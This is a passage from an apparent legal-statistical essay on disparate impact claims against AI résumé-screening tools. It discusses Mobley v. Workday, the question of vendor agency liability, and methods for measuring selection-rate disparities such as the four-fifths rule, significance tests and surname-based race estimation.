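Title VII keeps the *Wards Cove* rule that plaintiffs must show "each particular challenged employment practice" causes a disparity. An employer does not have to justify a specific practice if it proves that the practice did not cause the disparity.

The 1991 exception lets a court treat a whole process as one practice only if the plaintiff proves that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". Congress designated one memorandum as the only legislative history courts may consult on this point. Its example comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama set a minimum height and weight for prison guards. Both requirements were meant to measure strength, so under the memorandum a court may treat them as one "functionally-integrated" practice.

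A résumé score fits that description well because the system combines every input into a single number. But applicants may not need the exception. The workers in *Griggs* challenged whole aptitude tests without being asked which questions Black test-takers got wrong. By the same reasoning, a score that decides who advances is one practice, however many inputs it uses.

Treating the score as a test is also safer for plaintiffs than relying on the exception. Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out that an expert can rerun a model with one input changed. An employer could therefore argue that the elements are separable. Age claims can't use the exception at all.

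### Model, cutoff, feature, configuration or whole process

A model's score excludes nobody until someone acts on it, so the most natural practice to challenge at the logistics company is the use of the score with the cutoff, which together advanced 2,160 of 8,000 applicants. Challenging the cutoff alone would be awkward because the company could reply that other cutoffs on the same score would also produce a gap, in which case the problem lies in the ranking.

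An applicant could instead challenge one feature of the model, such as distance from the warehouse. This gives the court a simple rule to examine and an obvious remedy. But applicants rarely know the features before they sue, and a narrow claim is easy to defeat. If the company's expert removes distance from the model and the gap between groups remains because schools and past employers carry the same information, the applicant has challenged the wrong practice.

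Sometimes the challenged practice is the deployer's configuration. If a company sets the system to reject anyone without five years of continuous employment, that rule is an ordinary hiring requirement applied by software, and the company is the obvious defendant. The vendor's model matters only if it adds something to the company's instructions.

Recruiters complicate these choices because their decisions can offset the system's disparity. Suppose they hire 180 of the 1,800 white applicants whom the system advanced and 54 of the 360 Black applicants. The overall hiring rates are then almost equal, at 3 percent for white applicants and 2.7 percent for Black applicants, but the company would still have to answer for the screening step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees passed a written test for promotion at about two-thirds of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger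 share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the balanced result was no defence against claims by those the test had eliminated.

The case is harder when recruiters see every applicant's score and can choose whether to follow it. If nobody records how they used the scores, the applicants have a good argument that the model and the recruiters' judgment are inseparable. They would then challenge the two together as a single process.

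### Human discretion in *Watson* and *Dukes*

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that human judgment can be an employment practice open to a disparate impact challenge. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four promotions, and all four went to white candidates. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion, so it relied on its supervisors' opinions of the candidates. All of the supervisors were white. If disparate impact did not cover such subjective decisions, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to a discriminatory test and treating the result as subjective.

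For the same reason, the logistics company can't avoid a claim merely by having a recruiter approve each ranking. But four justices in *Watson* also wrote that plaintiffs must isolate the specific practice responsible for a disparity, and a majority adopted that view a year later in *Wards Cove*.

Discretion is much harder to challenge when many people exercise it in many places. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees. Women held roughly 70 percent of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores but only a third of the management jobs. Local managers decided most pay and promotions at about 3,400 stores, and the plaintiffs argued that this discretion was the common practice behind the disparity.

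The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four on this point, to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class. A class action requires a common question whose answer resolves an issue in every member's claim at once. The majority saw no such question, because managers using their own judgment may have had millions of different reasons for their decisions. It described Wal-Mart's policy as one against having uniform practices. The majority accepted that a biased test would be different, since everyone who took it could challenge the same test.

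A hiring model sold to many employers partly resembles both the test and the managers. The same software may score every applicant, but each employer chooses its settings, and each recruiter decides how much to trust the score. The main dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI hiring, is which comparison fits better.

### The first complaint against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023, but none of the employers. Suing a vendor can help plaintiffs because one case can reach applicants at hundreds of companies. However, the federal employment statutes regulate employers and employment agencies,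 and do not mention software vendors.

Workday responded that it was neither. On January 19, 2024, Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but let Mobley rewrite it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). Mobley had not specified whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024). Lin also found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (Proskauer, 2024). The complaint had therefore identified neither the practice nor the party responsible for it.

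### The vendor as an employer's agent

Mobley's new complaint argued that Workday was covered as an employment agency, as an agent of the employers, and as an indirect employer that interferes with people's access to jobs elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC, which then still pursued disparate impact, supported him. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on July 12, 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

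She rejected the employment agency theory. The statutes define an agency as a business that regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer", which she took to mean finding candidates rather than screening people who have already applied. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after he had decided to apply.

The agent theory succeeded. Title VII and the age and disability statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held third parties liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), for example, an outside company calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that led to lower payments to women, and the Second Circuit held it liable as an agent. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom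 to interview are also traditional employer functions. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating them to software from delegating them to a person.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lin, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin replied that the argument came too late and was wrong anyway. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and had reasoned that an employer facing liability would control its own supervisors. Neither reason applied to Workday, because it is a large company and nobody alleged that its customers tightly controlled its algorithms.

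At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if vendors couldn't be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable. The example is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for a tool's effects without knowing how it works.

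Lin also limited the theory to vendors whose products take part in choosing whom to hire. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and drop everyone over 40, or sent rejections by email, the makers of the spreadsheet and the email program would not be agents. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. He had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had read the application.

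Mobley named Workday's use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as the challenged practice. Workday objected that the tools vary by employer. Judge Lin accepted that they might, but found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory "common component", because so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged at most that Workday knew about the tools' effects.

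At this stage Lin had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true, so she decided only that a vendor can be an agent if its software does what he described. The ruling also does not protect employers from being sued, so if the logistics company let its vendor's system reject people automatically, applicants could sue both firms.

### The recommendation system as a "unified policy"

Mobley next asked to bring the age claim on behalf of others. Plaintiffs claiming age discrimination do this through a collective action, which people must join, whereas members of a typical class action for damages are included unless they opt out. The members of a collective must be "similarly situated". A judge usually first decides this based on the allegations, so that potential members can be notified of the case, and reconsiders it after the parties have exchanged evidence.

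Lin preliminarily certified the collective on May 16, 2025, in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She found that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy", defined as "use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". She thought the question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40 had the same answer for everyone in the collective, and she quoted the passage in *Dukes* about biased tests.

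Workday argued that it recommends nobody, so no one could have been denied a recommendation. But its own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature contradicted this. The feature extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that an applicant rated "low" might well count as not recommended. She left the parties to work out which ratings should count that way.

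Workday also pointed out that employers can switch the AI features on or off. Lin addressed this by defining the group to include only people aged 40 and over whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 24, 2020, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the person automatically. If the software merely applied criteria that the employer alone had chosen, Workday was in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet, and the applicant was not a member.

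Another objection was that any effect would differ between employers, especially if the software learned from each employer's existing staff. Lin answered that a company-wide practice nearly always has uneven effects. In a case about promotions at Costco, the company's expert found no sign of discrimination in some regions, but the court still looked at the national figures because Costco had set its promotion practices centrally. The comparison is imperfect because Costco ran all its regions, while Workday's customers are independent companies that make their own hiring decisions.

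Lin postponed that problem. The standard for preliminary approval is low, and she said Workday could later present evidence that its system does not operate in a unified way. In July 2025 she added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, to the collective. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and Lin again deferred the issue to the later stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

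### Direct liability under California law

In February 2024, Mobley amended his complaint to add a claim that Workday had helped its customers violate California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed that claim later that year because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination. By 2026, he and three other named plaintiffs were suing Workday under the California act for its own conduct, and Lin allowed that claim on June 22, 2026.

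*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes the ruling from the perspective of a firm that defends employers. Workday had argued that an agent should be liable only if its customer is. Lin rejected this argument because of *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. The California Supreme Court held in that case that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own regulated activities. A plaintiff can therefore challenge a vendor's model under California law without first proving a case against each employer that used it.

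Lin also decided that applicants outside California could rely on the act. HR Dive reported that Workday did not dispute that it designed, maintained and controlled the tools from its California headquarters. Lin reasoned that applying the act to conduct inside the state is not extraterritorial. This could help an applicant in a state without a similar law, but only if the vendor operates from California.

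The same order allowed Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor, to proceed with a new version of the disability claim Lin had dismissed in March. In it, she points to particular inputs, such as medical leave, as well as to the system as a whole. Lin removed a new theory, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff.

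Workday said that the claims are false, that its technology considers only job qualifications, and that its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her separate ruling that the age statute covers applicants (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). No appeals court has yet reviewed her reasoning on agency or the unified policy.

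### The fight over the class and the collective

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces to identify desirable applicants, which could reproduce racial and other biases at one employer after another. On this account, the shared practice is the training method, even if the resulting scores differ between employers. The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived within hours and to Mobley's résumé, which mentions Morehouse, a possible indicator of race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340.

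On November 10, Workday opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The arguments below are Workday's, and Lin has not ruled on any of them.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that the plaintiffs have combined three features that two different companies built and trained on different data:

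- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening.
- Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

Each Workday customer switches on and configures these features. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and the proposed classes would cover applicants for thousands of openings at hundreds of employers over six years. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

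Workday makes a more basic argument against the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' own declarations had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants to both groups report the same outcome, either rejection or no reply.

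That comparison is weak evidence of whether the features discriminate, because most job applications end in rejection. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every thirteen applications. Applicants would report mostly rejections from both groups of employers even if the AI made rejection considerably more likely for older people. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the feature and at employers without it.

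The numbers do weaken an inference that helped Mobley in 2024, when Lin treated Workday as the common denominator in more than 100 rejections. If fewer than one in five of the employers in the declarations had switched on a challenged feature, most of these rejections have only an application form in common. The plaintiffs would need records showing which applications the AI scored. Workday told Lin in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, if those customers consented, could identify Candidate Skills Match scores. A lack of evidence about individual members may therefore reflect which records the parties have obtained from Workday, and not only what happened to the applicants.

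The parties also dispute why the ages are missing. Lin had expected graduation years and work histories to serve as substitutes. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the plaintiffs asked in January 2026 for six more months to seek class certification. They complained that Workday had produced evidence late or incompletely, which had made them postpone "virtually all depositions". Whoever is to blame, the gap is a serious problem for the age claim, because Lin approved the collective on the basis that common evidence could show a disparity. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert has produced no such evidence for age.

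The expert's silence on causation also hurts the plaintiffs, though perhaps less at this stage. To win certification, they have to show that one body of evidence can answer the causation question for everyone, but they can wait until trial to prove the answer. Still, a judge may doubt that such evidence exists if the plaintiffs' own expert won't describe what it would establish.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The rulings could differ because a class action for damages generally requires common questions to predominate over individual ones, while a collective action does not.

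### When one model used by many employers is one practice

The clearest case is a model that gives the same résumé the same score for the same job, whichever employer is hiring. Every applicant then faces the same test, and whether it disadvantages a protected group doesn't depend on the employer. Applicants can face a shared test even when job postings differ. For example, a system might compare résumés with a different list of skills for each job but always give less credit to experience from before 2005, and that shared rule would be the challenged practice.

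The case is weaker if the vendor retrains the model on each employer's staff. A plaintiff could still challenge the training method, as the *Workday* plaintiffs do, but would need evidence that the method itself tends to produce the disparity. If the retrained models favour younger applicants at companies with young workforces and older applicants elsewhere, the workforces explain the difference, and the claims belong in separate cases against separate employers. Someone with access to the system could check by running the same résumés through many customers' versions and comparing the rankings.

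The score also has to affect decisions in a similar way at each employer. If every customer's software hides applicants below a certain score, the score excludes applicants at every employer. If some recruiters never look at it, their decisions resemble those of the Wal-Mart managers, and a court can't attribute the outcomes to the model without evidence from each employer. The vendor's liability also depends on how customers use the score, because a customer that ignores it has delegated nothing to the vendor. Lin wrote in 2025 that a vendor can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting applicants, so a person making the final choice does not by itself free the vendor from liability, though she has not yet said how much influence the score must have.

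These conditions favour smaller groups than the ones the *Workday* plaintiffs propose. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight both assess people who applied for a particular job, but they may use unrelated models. Fetch affects people a recruiter might have contacted about a job they never applied for. A court could treat each feature as its own practice and limit each group to applicants that feature scored at employers that used the results. Even a group drawn from only some of the 112 employers would let applicants share the cost of proving what the model does, which none could easily afford alone.

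## Measuring the disparity

Once applicants have identified a practice, they have to prove that it disadvantages a protected group. The usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. At the logistics company, 18 percent of Black applicants and 30 percent of white applicants advanced, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.60.

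Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, but the four-fifths rule never bound courts.

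Courts also use significance tests, because even a lottery rarely picks exactly the same share of two groups. The standard test for a difference between two proportions is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. The denominator is the typical size of a difference due to chance, which courts call a standard deviation, although statisticians would say standard error. If both groups had the same probability of being selected, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

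The ratio and the test can give opposite answers:

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | z | Shortfall in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 1,080 of 4,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 3.25 | 72 people |
| Small pool | 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 1.1 | 2.4 people |

In the large pool, the overall selection rate is 28.8 percent and the standard error is 0.0092, so the three-point gap is about 3.25 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 850 tries, so the disparity is almost certainly not an accident, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. At the overall rate, 1,152 people from group B would have advanced, 72 more than actually did. At group A's rate, the shortfall would be 120, so an expert has to specify the benchmark.

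The small pool has a much larger gap in percentage terms and fails the four-fifths rule. But chance would produce a gap like this about one time in four, and the ratio would rise above 0.80 if two more people from group B had advanced.

AI systems usually resemble the large pool, because a single system scores everyone who applies. With the same selection rates and mix of groups, z exceeds 1.96 at about 3,650 applicants. With a million applicants, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be enough. The logistics company's case is simpler because its gap fails the four-fifths rule and is more than ten standard errors wide.

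### "Two or three standard deviations"

The usual legal threshold comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand jury selection in Hidalgo County, Texas, where 79.1 percent of the population was Mexican-American. Over eleven years the county summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688. The Court calculated the standard deviation as the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12, which put the shortfall at 29 standard deviations. It wrote that for large samples a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

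Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court showed in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) how much the calculation depends on the comparison group. The district, in suburban St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The government compared them with all teachers in the city and the surrounding county, 15.4 percent of whom were Black. On that basis, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which had tried to maintain a half-Black teaching staff. Without the city, 5.7 percent of the teachers were Black, the expected number of Black hires was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine the right comparison.

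Justice Stevens, dissenting, reported a law clerk's calculation that even the smaller shortfall had only about a 5 percent likelihood of arising by chance. That is roughly right for a one-tailed test, which counts only shortfalls. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally large surpluses, gives about 8 percent, so the choice of test can decide the result in a borderline case.

Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but courts use the same measure for disparate impact. Most federal courts have settled on a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, according to the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014).

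### Choosing the comparison pool

In AI hiring, the natural pool is everyone the system scored, which is a better basis than the census figures in *Hazelwood*. Justice White also preferred applicant data, and he had reservations about the "relative neglect of applicant pool data" in an opinion covering both *Hazelwood* and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977).

Applicant data can still mislead if a requirement discourages people from applying. In *Dothard*, the Court allowed national figures on height and weight as evidence because a woman who knew she was below Alabama's minimum height for prison guards had no reason to apply. This problem matters less for a résumé-ranking system because applicants rarely know what lowers their score.

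A more common dispute is whether to count unqualified applicants. If the warehouse job legally requires a licence, the expert should remove people without one, since no lawful system would have advanced them. But if the plaintiffs are challenging how the system treats experience, the expert should not remove everyone with less than five years' experience, because that would hide the effect the plaintiffs are trying to measure.

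The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but when one person applies for twenty similar jobs, the twenty outcomes are not. Counting each application separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. An expert can count each person once or adjust the standard error to account for repeat applications.

### Whether a small but certain disparity is enough

*Jones* resembles the large-pool example. From 1999 to 2006, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. It fired anyone who tested positive for cocaine unless a medical review or second test cleared them, or they accepted rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension. The ten Black plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people.

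Black officers and cadets tested positive 55 times in 4,222 tests, or 1.3 percent, compared with 30 times in 10,835 tests for their white colleagues, or just under 0.3 percent. The difference was 7.14 standard deviations. But nearly everyone passed, so the Black pass rate was about 99 percent of the white pass rate. The trial judge ruled for the city under the four-fifths rule and wrote that "the question is not even close" (Califano and Kappelman 2012).

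The First Circuit reversed, holding that plaintiffs do not have to prove "practical significance" (a disparity large enough to matter) to establish a prima facie case. It found no accepted way to measure practical significance and thought the four-fifths rule a poor substitute. If a department fired 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers, it would satisfy the rule because 82 percent of the Black officers would keep their jobs, more than four-fifths of the rate for white officers. If the rule compared firing rates instead, the department would fail it, but it would also fail if it fired only one Black officer and no white officers. The court added that the importance of a disparity depends on the harm, since a slightly higher chance of being fired as a drug user is worse than a slightly lower score on one part of a promotion test.

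Other courts have required a sizable disparity. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), Black police officers passed a written promotion test at 87 percent of the rate for white officers, a gap of 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, found the difference too small, partly because it would not have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed. Maatman and Riley (2014) note that *Jones* also conflicts with the Tenth Circuit's approach. In *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, Stenger (2015) argues that courts should require practical significance.

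The First Circuit acknowledged good arguments for requiring that a disparity be more than trivially small. The EEOC's guidelines seem to require it, very small gaps are unlikely to conceal an intent to discriminate, and trying to remove one might make matters worse. But the court thought two other features of the law would keep most trivial disparities out of court. Proving that a small gap is not due to chance takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often lack. And if the employer justifies its practice, the plaintiffs must show that an alternative would produce an even smaller gap.

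AI weakens both safeguards. Deployed systems normally produce large samples, and an expert with access to the model can test many alternatives on the same applications. The case for requiring a minimum disparity is therefore stronger than it was in 2014. That does not justify setting the threshold at a ratio of 0.80, because a ratio of 0.90 can still mean 120 lost interviews a year at one company.

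The second safeguard did not end the Boston case. In 2016 the appeals court held that the hair test was job-related but that a factfinder could still conclude that another method would have had less impact on Black workers, according to Mealey's (2017).

For now, the large-pool disparity would probably establish a prima facie case in Boston but might fail in New York or Denver. The Ninth Circuit, where *Workday* is pending, has criticised the four-fifths rule and accepted 1.96 standard deviations as the threshold for statistical significance. It is less clear how the court would treat a tiny gap found in millions of applications.

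### Stages, cutoffs and ranked lists

The stage at which an expert measures disparity can reverse the result. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed a written test, for an impact ratio of 0.68, but the state then promoted Black candidates at about 1.7 times the white rate. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the promotion rates excuse the disparity in test results.

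The Court relied on Title VII's reference to depriving "any individual" of opportunities. The four Black employees who sued had failed the test after almost two years as provisional supervisors, and the promotion of other Black candidates did nothing for them. But that test eliminated everyone who failed it. If recruiters treat an AI score as one of several considerations, the employer can argue that the score eliminates nobody and that only the final result counts.

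Scores also raise the question of where to draw the line. In *Teal*, Black candidates scored 6.7 percentage points lower on average, and the state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the impact. Moving a cutoff changes the impact ratio even if the scores stay the same. Suppose two groups' scores both follow a bell curve of the same width, but group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower:

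| Share of group A above the cutoff | Share of group B above the cutoff | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.6% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

The same model can pass the four-fifths rule at a generous cutoff and fail badly at a strict one. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants therefore learns little about its own impact ratio from a vendor's assurance that the product's ratio is 0.88.

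When a ranked list has no official cutoff, the best one to use is how far down the list recruiters read. If they open the first 50 profiles for each job, the relevant rate is the share of each group's applicants who reach the top 50. If nobody recorded which profiles recruiters opened, an expert can calculate the ratio of the groups' rates at several cutoffs and compare the groups' average ranks.

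New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, uses a simpler measure. For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure allows comparison across products, but in the example above it would give a ratio of nearly 0.80 even for the employer that interviews only the top tenth.

### Age bands and combined traits

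Combining everyone in a protected group can hide a disparity within it. For example, a system might advance 20 percent of applicants under 40, 26 percent of those in their forties and 14 percent of those 50 and over. If the two older groups are the same size, 20 percent of all applicants 40 and over advance, so comparing them with applicants under 40 would show no disparity.

In the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), employees over 50 challenged a car-glass manufacturer's layoff of about 100 salaried workers in March 2009. The court let them compare people aged 50 and over with everyone younger. It reasoned that the statute forbids discrimination based on age, and that the age-40 threshold only determines whom it protects. It also relied on *Teal*, reasoning that favourable treatment of workers in their forties does not help a 55-year-old who has lost a job.

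The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had all rejected such claims. The Eighth worried that employers would have to achieve statistical parity among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups". The Second thought that any plaintiff could use their own age as the boundary. Searching for the best boundary does make false positives more likely. An expert who runs five independent tests at the 5 percent level has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" result where no difference exists. The chance is lower for overlapping age bands, because they are not independent, but the problem remains.

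The Third Circuit treated this as a question about the quality of the evidence. Judges can ask whether the result holds at other age boundaries and whether the expert had a reason, before seeing the data, for choosing one. The court sent the case back partly because the plaintiffs' expert had not corrected for running several tests. It also ruled out bands with an upper limit, such as 50 to 55, because the statute protects older workers only against treatment that favours younger ones. Experts can instead treat age as continuous and estimate how the chance of advancing changes with each additional year. This leaves no boundary to manipulate, and it is easier with AI data than with the 100 layoffs in that case.

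Measuring disparities by race and sex separately can miss a disparity affecting a group defined by both. Suppose a system receives 1,000 applications from each of four groups and advances 30 percent of white men, 32 percent of white women, 31 percent of Black men and 22 percent of Black women. The impact ratio is about 0.85 for Black applicants and 0.89 for women, so both pass the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for Black women compared with white women is only 0.69, which fails it.

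Courts have disagreed about whether Black women can claim as a distinct group. A federal trial court in Missouri refused to let them in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), while the Fifth Circuit recognised discrimination against Black women in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Local Law 144 requires auditors to report impact ratios for combinations of race and sex. Each division makes the samples smaller, so an employer with 60 Black women among its applicants may have a serious disparity that no test can distinguish from chance.

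### Systems that change over time

Employers and vendors retrain models, adjust weights and move cutoffs, which can leave too few results from any one version to test. Combining results from several periods helps. In Boston, the disparity was significant in only three of the eight years when each was tested separately, though two others came close at 1.92 and 1.95 standard deviations. In the Fourth Circuit's *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a jury-selection case, one year's sample was too small to support an inference of discrimination, so the court examined seven years.

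Combining results from different years makes sense only if the practice stayed substantially the same. The Boston plaintiffs defined the challenged practice by the elements common to every year's hair test. The department objected that the same people appeared in several years' results, but raised this too late for the First Circuit to consider.

Combining results from different versions of an AI system can create a disparity that none of the versions produced. Suppose the first version advances 40 percent of every group and the second, with a stricter cutoff, advances 20 percent of every group. If 3,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply under the first version, and 1,000 white and 3,000 Black applicants apply under the second, then 35 percent of white applicants and 25 percent of Black applicants advance overall. The impact ratio is 0.71, although each version advanced both groups at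 the same rate.

The usual solution is to calculate the expected number of selections for each version of the model, compare it with the actual number, and add up the differences, which in this example sum to zero. The same method preserves the evidence if a vendor fixes a biased model halfway through the year, since people rejected before the fix can still challenge the earlier version. Pooling data across employers raises similar problems and questions about causation.

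### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and deployers often don't have that information. Many employers ask applicants for their race and sex, but some decline to answer. Credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race except for home loans. In *Workday*, the missing information is age.

Courts have long accepted approximations. The jury figures in *Castaneda* were based on surnames, because the jury lists did not record ethnicity. A Texas court had objected that some women on the lists might be Mexican-Americans with Anglo-American husbands' surnames. Missing these women would have exaggerated the gap, because the census figure included people who spoke Spanish as well as those with Spanish surnames. But this error could hardly explain a 40-point difference, and the state offered no evidence on the point.

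The best-known modern method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data and the CFPB later used to examine car lending. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname. In the 2010 census, about 71 percent of Americans named Smith were white and 23 percent were Black. It then adjusts those figures for the person's neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds that a Smith living there is Black rather than white rise from 23 to 71 to 92 to 71, or about a 56 percent chance of being Black if only these two groups are considered.

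The estimates are less reliable for Black people than for Hispanic or Asian people, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. They can also be wrong for an applicant pool even if they are right for the population, since the people who apply from a neighbourhood may not resemble everyone who lives there.

The estimate also depends on how an expert uses the probabilities. At the logistics company, 4,800 of the 5,600 applicants who live within fifteen miles are white, and so are half of the 2,400 who live farther away. An expert who used only addresses and labelled everyone nearby as white and everyone else as Black would compare selection rates of 36 and 6 percent, and would estimate an impact ratio of 0.17 when the true ratio is 0.60. The error is so large because the expert guesses race from the same information that drives the system's rankings.

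A better approach counts each person fractionally, so that someone nearby counts as six-sevenths white and one-seventh Black. This gives the correct rates of 30 and 18 percent, but only because the system treats Black and white applicants who live the same distance away identically. If the system had advanced 1,872 white and 144 Black applicants from the nearby group, the true rates would be 32.4 and 10.8 percent. The fractional count would still give 30 and 18 percent, missing the additional disparity.

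If some applicants reported their race, an expert can check for such errors by comparing the estimates with their answers. The check is imperfect because people who answer may differ from those who don't. The usual significance test also treats every estimate as certain, so the expert has to widen the margin of error. This rarely matters for a gap of ten standard errors, but it could make a gap of two or three statistically insignificant.

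## Proving that the system caused the disparity

A gap of ten standard errors rules out chance, but it does not show that the AI system produced the gap. Title VII requires plaintiffs to prove that the employer uses a particular practice that "causes a disparate impact". In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court explained that without proof of causation, employers could be held liable for "the myriad of innocent causes" of imbalances in their workforces. Congress kept the causation requirement in 1991.

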